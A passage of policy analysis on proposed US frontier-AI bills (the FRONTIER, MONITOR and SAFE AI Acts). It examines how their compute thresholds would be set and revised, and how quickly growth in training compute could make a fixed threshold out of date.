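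A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a power to raise the limits on compute, revenue and spending but mentions no power to lower them. A power only to raise the limits would let the government exempt older or cheaper models as chips improve. It would not let the government cover capable models that developers could train with less than 10^26 FLOP by using better methods. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the same official would also have to license independent auditors, define a substantial modification to a model and set up incident reporting. The official might well leave the thresholds until last.

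Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the government's powers under the new version, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, but gives no compute threshold for any of them. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so its definition of "advanced" would matter even more than California's threshold, which mostly triggers paperwork. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development.

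*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that the SAFE AI bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes", but does not explain how the bill would define a frontier model. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the growth rate since GPT-4, the largest training run would be about five times as large by then, so a 25-fold margin on any fixed threshold in the bill would shrink to about fivefold before the threshold applied to anyone.

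According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". None of the designs above includes this power. If the center used it to hold growth in training compute to twofold a year, a threshold at ten times the largest run would last 3.3 years instead of 2.1. Methods would still improve, and developers could still train more capable models below the threshold each year.
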